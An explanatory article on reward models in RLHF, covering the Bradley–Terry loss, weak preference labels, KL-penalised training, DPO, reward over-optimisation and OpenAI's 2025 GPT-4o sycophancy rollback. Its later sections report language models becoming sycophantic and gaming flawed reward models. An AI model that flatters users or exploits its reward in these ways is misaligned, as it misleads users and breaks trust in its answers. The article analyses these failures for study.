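# Reward modelling and the problem of weak preference labels

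## What a reward model is and how it learns from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. Developers train it on human judgements, usually about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then use the scores to train the language model that writes the answers, which is called the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It helped turn models that only continue a text into assistants that answer questions, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

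The procedure depends on preference labels, which are judgements that one answer is better than another. As language models grow more capable, the labeller may understand the subject less well than the model being trained. Such a labeller makes mistakes, and the reward model learns from the mistaken labels as well as the correct ones.

### Why a model does the scoring

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, and training makes the actions with high numbers more likely. In an Atari game, the number is the score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that answering emails or running a business comes with no such number, because the goal exists only in the user's intentions. The same is true of most of what people ask of a language model, since no program can compute whether an answer is helpful or honest.

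ROUGE, a standard proxy for the quality of a summary, counts the words and phrases that the summary shares with one a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score was also the one labellers preferred. For summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples, the two matched about 57% of the time. For summaries from the paper's better models, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the learned reward models still agreed with them 62% of the time.

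A person could in principle score every attempt, but reinforcement learning needs too many. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues called direct human scoring prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected human judgements on a small sample, fitted a model to them, and used the model to score the rest. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

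Reward modelling assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues say this assumption holds for many tasks but not all. They give yes-or-no questions as a counterexample, because judging the answer takes about as much knowledge as giving it.

Many benchmark questions, such as those on a multiple-choice exam, have a right answer that is fixed in advance and depends only on the question, so a program can mark responses against an answer key. Preference labels have no such key, because whether answer A beats answer B depends on both answers, on what the labeller checked, and on how much the labeller values, say, brevity over detail. Both tasks involve choosing among a few options and yield a percentage, but a reward model's accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with the labellers.

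Questions with an answer key are also a small part of what people ask language models for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. About 18% were classification or question answering, and about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 tuned with a reward model. The team also tuned two GPT-3 models on collections of academic benchmark tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time over one and 79% over the other.

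### Comparisons instead of grades

Most projects ask labellers to compare answers rather than give each one a mark out of, say, seven. Marking requires each labeller to keep a stable scale in mind, and one person's five may be another's three. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning.

The evidence for using comparisons instead of ratings is decent but not overwhelming. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and finds that identical text received ratings across the entire scale. Some of that spread arises because people use the scale differently, a problem that comparisons avoid. Some of it, according to the paper, arises because people have no real opinion about a routine greeting or a plain factual reply, and forcing them to choose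 between two greetings would not give them one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reviews older survey research on ratings and comparisons. Alwin and Krosnick found in 1985 that rankings and ratings captured people's overall preferences about equally well. McCarty and Shrum reported in 2000 that forced choices separated the options more clearly and gave fewer extreme scores.

Comparisons also lose the strength of a preference, because "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" become the same label. Meta tried to preserve this information when it trained Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap in score where labellers had expressed a stronger preference. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 because the team saw the benefit shrink after scaling up training.

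The labellers have changed over the years. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They chose them using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful answers. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

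Ordinary users also label comparisons. The French government runs a public site where people compare different models' answers in French. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the votes and the weekly leaderboard that the site's operators compute from them. It also warns that the users are self-selected and choose their own prompts.

Increasingly, the labeller is another language model, chiefly because human comparisons are expensive. This also lets researchers study what happens when the labeller is less capable than the model it trains. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a typical set-up, dividing a set of human preference data in two. A small model, the weak supervisor, learns from the human labels on one half and then labels the other half. A larger model, the strong student, learns from those labels alone. A second copy of the larger model learns from human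 labels and serves as the strong ceiling, the level the student might have reached with good supervision. The weak supervisor has between 1 and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the student has 8 billion.

The human labels in such an experiment are called ground truth or gold labels by convention, but they are people's judgements, and there is no answer key to check them against either.

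### From a language model to a score

Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and a label. The reward model starts as a language model, usually one already trained to follow instructions, so it already encodes a working knowledge of language and the subjects people ask about.

A language model turns the text it has read so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every possible next word or word fragment (token). To make a reward model, developers remove that last layer and put in its place a layer with a single output. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives the usual form:

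r(x, y) = h · w

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the hidden state at the final token, and w is a list of weights as long as h. The final token is the natural place to read the score because the network has processed the whole answer only at that point. Stiennon and colleagues started w at random values. Training then adjusts w and, in most projects, the rest of the network.

Some projects keep the rest of the network frozen to save computing power. *OR Else* (2026) reports on a frozen Llama model of 1 billion parameters with a trainable head of about one million. It learned from 8,000 pairs but picked the preferred answer in only 60–61% of those same pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a much larger reward model, which starts from a Qwen model of 72 billion parameters.

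The network scores each answer without access to the others. Subtracting one score from another then gives the comparison. This saves a lot of computation, because nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs but need only nine passes through the network. It also means that the network cannot detect, for example, that two answers contradict each other and that one of them must therefore be wrong.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the 36 pairs from a prompt among pairs from other prompts, the same answer recurred in different pairs, and the reward model overfitted (it memorised its examples instead of learning something general) within a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update solved the problem. They also chose a reward model of 6 billion parameters, even for a policy of 175 billion, because training at the larger size could be unstable. The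 reward model was therefore much smaller than the largest model it scored, though its labels came from people.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and the loss

Two scores have to become a prediction about a label. Nearly all reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that the labeller prefers the first is

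P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and the further the first score rises above the second, the closer P comes to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other.

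The formula assumes that preferences follow a single ranking. If P favours A over B and B over C, then A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, so the model must also favour A over C. Real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives this as the reason to look for a richer model. Even if three people each rank A, B and C consistently, their majority vote can be circular when their rankings differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defends the formula on the modest grounds that it yields a simple loss and that using it doesn't require believing human values are literally a single number.

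The loss is the quantity that training makes smaller. Write q for the label: q = 1 if the labeller chose the first answer, q = 0 if the second. Then

loss = −q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

This is the cross-entropy loss, and minimising it amounts to logistic regression on differences in score. For a hard label, a plain choice, only one of the two terms is nonzero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. A soft label is a value of q between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues set q to 0.5 when a labeller called two options equally good, and left the pair out when the labeller could not compare them.

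Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and P = σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller chose the first answer and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if they chose the second.

How strongly an example changes the network depends on the gradient, or slope, of the loss. The gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is P − q. Training widens the gap when this value is negative and narrows it when the value is positive. If the value stays positive, training eventually reverses the gap.

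| Label q (for the first answer) | Loss | Gradient P − q | Effect on the gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first answer better) | 0.37 | −0.31 | widens |
| 0 (the same label, flipped) | 1.17 | +0.69 | narrows, strongly |
| 0.6 (soft label) | 0.69 | +0.09 | narrows slightly |
| 0.5 (tie) | 0.77 | +0.19 | narrows |

The flipped label pulls in the wrong direction, and more than twice as hard as the correct one would. The ratio between the two pulls is P/(1 − P), or e raised to the gap. It is 2.2 at a gap of 0.8 and about 20 at a gap of 3, where the model gives its choice a probability of 95%. A wrong label therefore pulls hardest on the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly with the most confidence.

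Christiano and colleagues reasoned that a human rater has a constant chance of making a mistake, however obvious the choice. They therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. This limits the loss from any single label to −ln 0.05, about 3.0, whereas under the plain formula the loss from one absurd label can grow without limit. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues give the plain formula for language models.

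With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when P is 0.6, which happens at a gap of 0.41. The gap of 0.8 in the example puts P above 0.6, so training brings the two scores closer together, even though the first answer is the better one according to both the model and the label.

A weak supervisor that is itself a model can label each comparison with a probability, called a soft label, instead of only a choice. Le and colleagues train their students on soft labels and show that the resulting loss equals the average hard-label loss when each label is drawn at random with the supervisor's probabilities. When the supervisor is unsure, its label pushes the student less strongly toward either choice. This helps only if the supervisor is unsure where it is likely to be wrong, since a mistaken soft label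 of 0.98 does about as much harm as a mistaken hard label.

One pass through the data is usually enough. Lambert calls a single pass the most common practice, since more passes lead to overfitting, and *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that one pass gave better results than longer schedules. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports two passes, also deliberately keeping training short to avoid brittle patterns in the scores.

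### What the accuracy and the scores mean

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer marked as better in the reference label. The pairs should preferably come from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is unrealistic because the people who supply the reference labels often disagree with each other.

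For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the tastes of particular labellers. But even for labellers in the training groups, the reward models behind this celebrated product failed to predict the labeller's choice on more than a quarter of pairs.

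Larger reward models and more training data both improve accuracy, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of pairs it was tested on. The same team tested a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on several kinds. On ordinary pairs of news summaries, which it had not been trained on, it agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time. When labellers had made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that an action was attributed to the wrong person, it scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. The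 model's accuracy would therefore differ greatly between benchmarks with different shares of easy pairs.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect how far apart the two scores are. A pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 counts as one success, as does a pair scored 0.41 and 0.40. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends also checking calibration (whether the model is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%) and how a policy behaves after training on the scores.

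The raw score has no meaning by itself. Adding 10 to both scores in the worked pair would make them 11.2 and 10.4 but leave the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. One could even add a different constant for every prompt without affecting any comparison in the data, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. So scores of 1.2 for a poem and 0.4 for a piece of tax advice do not show that the poem is the better answer. Developers usually fix an arbitrary zero once training ends. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. This sets the overall level but does not make comparisons across prompts any more reliable. The spread of the scores does carry information, since doubling both scores in the worked pair would widen the gap to 1.6 and raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.83.

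### Reward models that write out a judgement

The main alternative to a network that outputs a single number is a language model that keeps its ordinary last layer and writes its verdict in words. Researchers call it a generative reward model or, when it is a general-purpose model working from instructions, LLM-as-a-judge. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. The judge receives the user's question and both answers, writes a short comparison, and ends with a verdict of A, B, or a tie. It must also ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that such judges tend to be swayed by both.

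A judge that takes both answers as input can compare them directly, but its verdicts may not form a consistent ranking. It can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible for a network that gives each answer a single score.

Developers can also train a model specifically to be such a judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes training a conventional and a generative reward model on the same human comparisons. The conventional one started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The generative one, which writes a critique and then a score, did not work when trained from that model. It worked only when trained from a model that had already learned to reason at length before answering.

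Opinions differ on whether single-number or generative reward models are better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists the common criticisms that single-number models give no reasons, pick up biases easily, and make no use of the language model's ability to write. It adds that generative models generalize better to unfamiliar data. Lambert writes that generative models tend to score lower than single-number models on reward model benchmarks. These claims concern different tests and may both be true, but neither settles whether the written reasoning itself makes the verdict more accurate.

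Reward models are also used for tasks that have an answer key. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect" and estimates the chance that a new solution is correct. A process reward model does the same for each step of a solution. Both can learn from single answers, without comparisons, and their labels can be checked against something other than opinion.

### How the method developed

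Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds per choice. Between half an hour and five hours of this feedback was enough for the system to learn most of the tasks. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

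A year later Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned the technique into a research programme. They separated learning what the user wants, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. They were already considering weak labellers, and proposed that for tasks too complex for a person to judge unaided, systems from one round of training should help the person evaluate the next. They also warned that the programme might not succeed.

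Researchers at OpenAI then applied reward modelling to language. A first attempt by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 produced summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers did not. This was an early case of a reward model accurately learning from labels that did not reflect what the researchers wanted. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, checked their work constantly, and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

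Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from writing summaries to following instructions in general. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, and its reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT followed within the year, using the same methods with slightly different data collection.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

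From late 2024, part of the field moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against tests. This removes the need for a learned reward model and for labellers, who can be fooled. Lambert, who helped coin the term, traces the method's spread through two openly documented training recipes. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs and then a short final stage of verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 instead used a long stage of verifiable rewards on reasoning problems and added reward models for general preferences only in the last stage, to polish the result.

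Later recipes divide the work the same way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, describes a separate checking program for each kind of task that a program can check. For other tasks, a generative reward model compares the new answer with a fixed reference answer, and the developers convert its score into a Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer wins, which is the reward. They lower the reward for long answers and give none to answers with fabricated citations or overconfident claims. *Nemotron-Cascade* keeps the older design, a reward model that outputs a single number and is fitted to human comparisons. The companies with the strongest models no longer publish full recipes, so the evidence on current practice comes mostly from open models like these.

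An automatic check can confirm that a proof ends in the right number without testing whether anyone can follow it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) starts from the observation that a verifiable reward leaves large parts of an answer's quality unconstrained. For tasks that no program can check, the paper lists the methods developers use today: language models as judges, written scoring rubrics, pairwise generative reward models, and rewards from the model's own probabilities. All of these must still reduce quality to a number, and all but the last still depend on a judge.

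Some developers train the policy without a reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, adjusts the policy directly from the labelled pairs. The labels matter just as much in this method, because they are the only information about which answer was better.

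## How the reward model shapes the language model's behaviour

A reward model affects users only after developers train a policy on its scores. That training makes some answers much more common and others much rarer, so a modest error in the scores can cause a large change in what the policy writes.

### The reinforcement learning step

Developers start from a language model they have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. They freeze one copy, the reference model, and train a second copy, the policy. In each round, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next round uses fresh answers from the adjusted policy. Many projects have used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that also limits how much the policy can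 change in one round.

No labeller takes part in these rounds. The labellers compared answers from an earlier model, and the reward model now has to score answers that nobody has judged. Its scores become less reliable as the new answers grow less like those in the labelled pairs. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

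maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy π gives the answer y with probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). E is the average over prompts and over the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises that divergence.

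In practice, the training algorithm uses a corrected score for each answer, r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). With β = 0.5, an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model loses 1.15 points. The penalty also keeps answers varied, since without it the policy could settle on a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

### The policy that training aims for

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

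π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the solution is often written π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". A language model has far too many possible answers for developers to compute Z(x) directly, so they approximate the solution through rounds of sampling.

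According to the formula, training reweights answers that the reference model could already give. If one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^(1/β) in favour of the higher-scoring answer, or about 7.4 when β is 0.5. Only the gaps between scores for the same prompt matter, as in the Bradley–Terry loss, and the preference labels determine those gaps.

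The percentages below describe this solution. Training pushes the model towards it, but a real run may stop well short, and a short run would show a smaller shift.

### How a labelling error becomes an incentive

Suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers to some prompt are flattering and wrong, and the other 90% are correct. Suppose also that all of them would deserve the same score apart from one error: the reward model overrates the flattering answers by 2 points. With β = 0.5, each flattering answer gets a weight of e^(2/0.5) = e⁴, about 55, against 1 for each correct answer. The new share of flattering answers is

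0.1 × 54.6 / (0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9) = 0.86

| β | Weight of a flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

The penalty fails to prevent this because the error adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. At β = 0.5, moving from 10% to 86% raises the average score by about 1.5 points and incurs a penalty of about 0.8.

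A more realistic assumption is that correct answers deserve a higher score than flattering ones, for example by 1 point. An accurate reward model would then cut the share of flattering answers from 10% to 1.5%. With the same 2-point error in favour of flattering answers, the reward model scores them 1 point above correct answers, and their share rises to 45%.

An error of 2 points is large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to labellers choosing a flattering answer over a correct one 88% of the time. But a milder bias can have as large an effect when the penalty β is low. If labellers choose the flattering answer 60% of the time and the reward model fits their choices exactly, it scores the flattering answer 0.41 points higher. The policy's share of flattering answers then rises from 10% to 20% at β = 0.5, and to 86% at β = 0.1, far above the 60% rate at which labellers chose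 them.

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what the user believes, even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of the calculation above. Under the exact solution, the share of sycophantic answers to a prompt rises if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher over those answers than over the rest. When β is large and training changes the policy little, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores. When β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh all the others.

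If correct answers all score 0, while 95% of flattering answers score −1 and 5% score 5, the flattering answers average −0.7. A developer who checked only the averages would see no problem. When the KL penalty weight β is 10, training slightly reduces flattering answers as a share of the model's output, from 10% to 9.5%. When β is 0.5, training raises their share from 10% to 99%.

The size of the shift also depends on the reference model. If that model almost never agrees with a user's false belief, training has few agreeing answers to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward gaps were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

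### Training on the labels directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the exact solution to express the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z(x) cancels. That leaves a loss that a developer can compute from the policy, the reference model and the labelled pairs:

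loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here y_w is the answer the label marks as better, y_l is the other answer, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. The policy now provides the scores. An answer's implicit score is high if the policy is more likely than the reference model to give it. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with PPO and was simpler to run.

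Training the policy directly on preference labels, without a reward model, doesn't remove the labelling errors. A flipped label trains the policy to make the worse answer more likely relative to the better one. As in reward modelling, the effect is largest on the pairs that the model had most confidently ranked correctly.

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled answers. In online DPO, the policy generates new pairs of answers during training, and a judge, usually another model, labels them. The judge's errors can then steer the policy towards kinds of answers that were not in any original dataset.

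### Over-optimisation

The worked example set the reward model's error in advance. In practice, the error tends to grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. At first the policy's answers improve along with their scores, but later the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

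The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

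They optimised in two ways, using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, but it also exploits errors in the proxy. If the flattering answers in the earlier example always score highest, sampling 19 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a flattering answer 86% of the time.

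With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves using the distance d = √KL between the starting and the optimised policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The fitted coefficient a describes the early gain and b the later loss, so the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before its quality declined. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

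Two of their findings are less intuitive. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, although the team tried only two sizes. Adding the KL penalty to reinforcement learning had an effect like stopping the run earlier, and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. The team warned that the KL penalty result might depend heavily on their training settings.

The gold model defined what counted as correct, so the labels in this experiment contained no errors, and the decline came entirely from the proxies' failure to generalise from them. Gao and colleagues point out that a mismatch between the labels and what people want is a further source of over-optimisation, which their design could not capture. A weak labeller adds that problem to the one they measured. If the gold model had given flattery higher scores, the gold curve could have kept rising while the answers got worse.

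DPO has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, models did best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse with the rest. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and its implicit scores tracked answer length much more closely than those of the larger models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

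Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units.

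They tested the part of the rule that concerns M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely. It still fitted fairly well when they randomly flipped 33.6% of the labels, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy. The random flips were also less harmful than consistent bias because they fell mostly on pairs with similar scores and tended to cancel out as the data grew, unlike the errors of a labeller who consistently prefers flattery.

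### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes both the training and the testing. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

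OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes this likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

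The GPT-4o update used user ratings in training, but it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no weights for the signals and reported no training run without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, had said more simply that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

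Changing the weights of the signals that make up the reward could make a language model more flattering even if no signal gets worse. Suppose flattering answers score 1 point lower than honest ones on the main signal and 1 point higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 70% and user ratings have 30%, flattering answers score 0.4 points lower overall, and training makes them rarer. If the weights are 40% and 60%, flattering answers score 0.2 points higher overall, and the same training makes them more common.

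OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this test shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called that the wrong decision.

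### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

A reward model's pairwise accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, and every wrongly ranked pair counts equally. During training, however, the policy keeps producing new answers and shifts most towards those with the highest scores. Some of these answers score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and stronger optimisation produces more of both.

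Suppose one answer in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model scores 5 points above everything else. The other answers have about the same score as each other, and the reward model ranks them correctly. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain a nonsense answer, so the accuracy is 99.8%, and a test on 500 pairs would include about one failure. With β = 0.5, the exact solution produces nonsense 96% of the time. A reward model that was wrong on 30% of pairs would do far less harm if it confused only answers of nearly equal quality.

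The opposite failure is possible too. If a reward model ranked every pair correctly but separated the scores by only 0.01 points, a policy trained at β = 0.5 would barely change.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which optimisation turns scoring errors into bad answers, and two matter most here. The milder one is random error. An answer with a very high score is probably both good and lucky, so selecting for score partly selects for luck. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, about half of the apparent improvement is real. Quality can't fall under those assumptions, but it did fall in their experiments. They attribute this mainly to the policy leaving the range of answers on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in that range, the reward model might learn to score length. The policy would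 then write answers so long that the extra length no longer helped, while the score kept rising.

Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the resulting policy, though their results differ on how weak. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. In the 2024 experiments with DPO by Rafailov and colleagues, the accuracy of the implicit scores had no discernible relation to performance among models of the same size. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies, but its reward models were built on Longformer, an older and much smaller kind of network, so the study is weak evidence for current systems.

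*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, argues that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results, and that it is a better guide for best-of-n sampling than for PPO. This is plausible, since best-of-n chooses among answers from an unchanged model, while PPO changes the model that writes them. The distinction also affects the evidence on weak labels, because OpenAI's 2023 test of them measured the reward models but did not train a policy.

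*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) directly compared the accuracy of language-model judges with the results of training on their labels. The judges were trained to evaluate short stories and then used to label pairs in online DPO. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. Within a single training run of a reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

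In these results, "better" means preferred by a 32-billion-parameter judge model, which was trained on Reddit votes and itself gave verdicts without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the policies from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to even. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of written reasoning. A high rating did not always mean good writing, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line.

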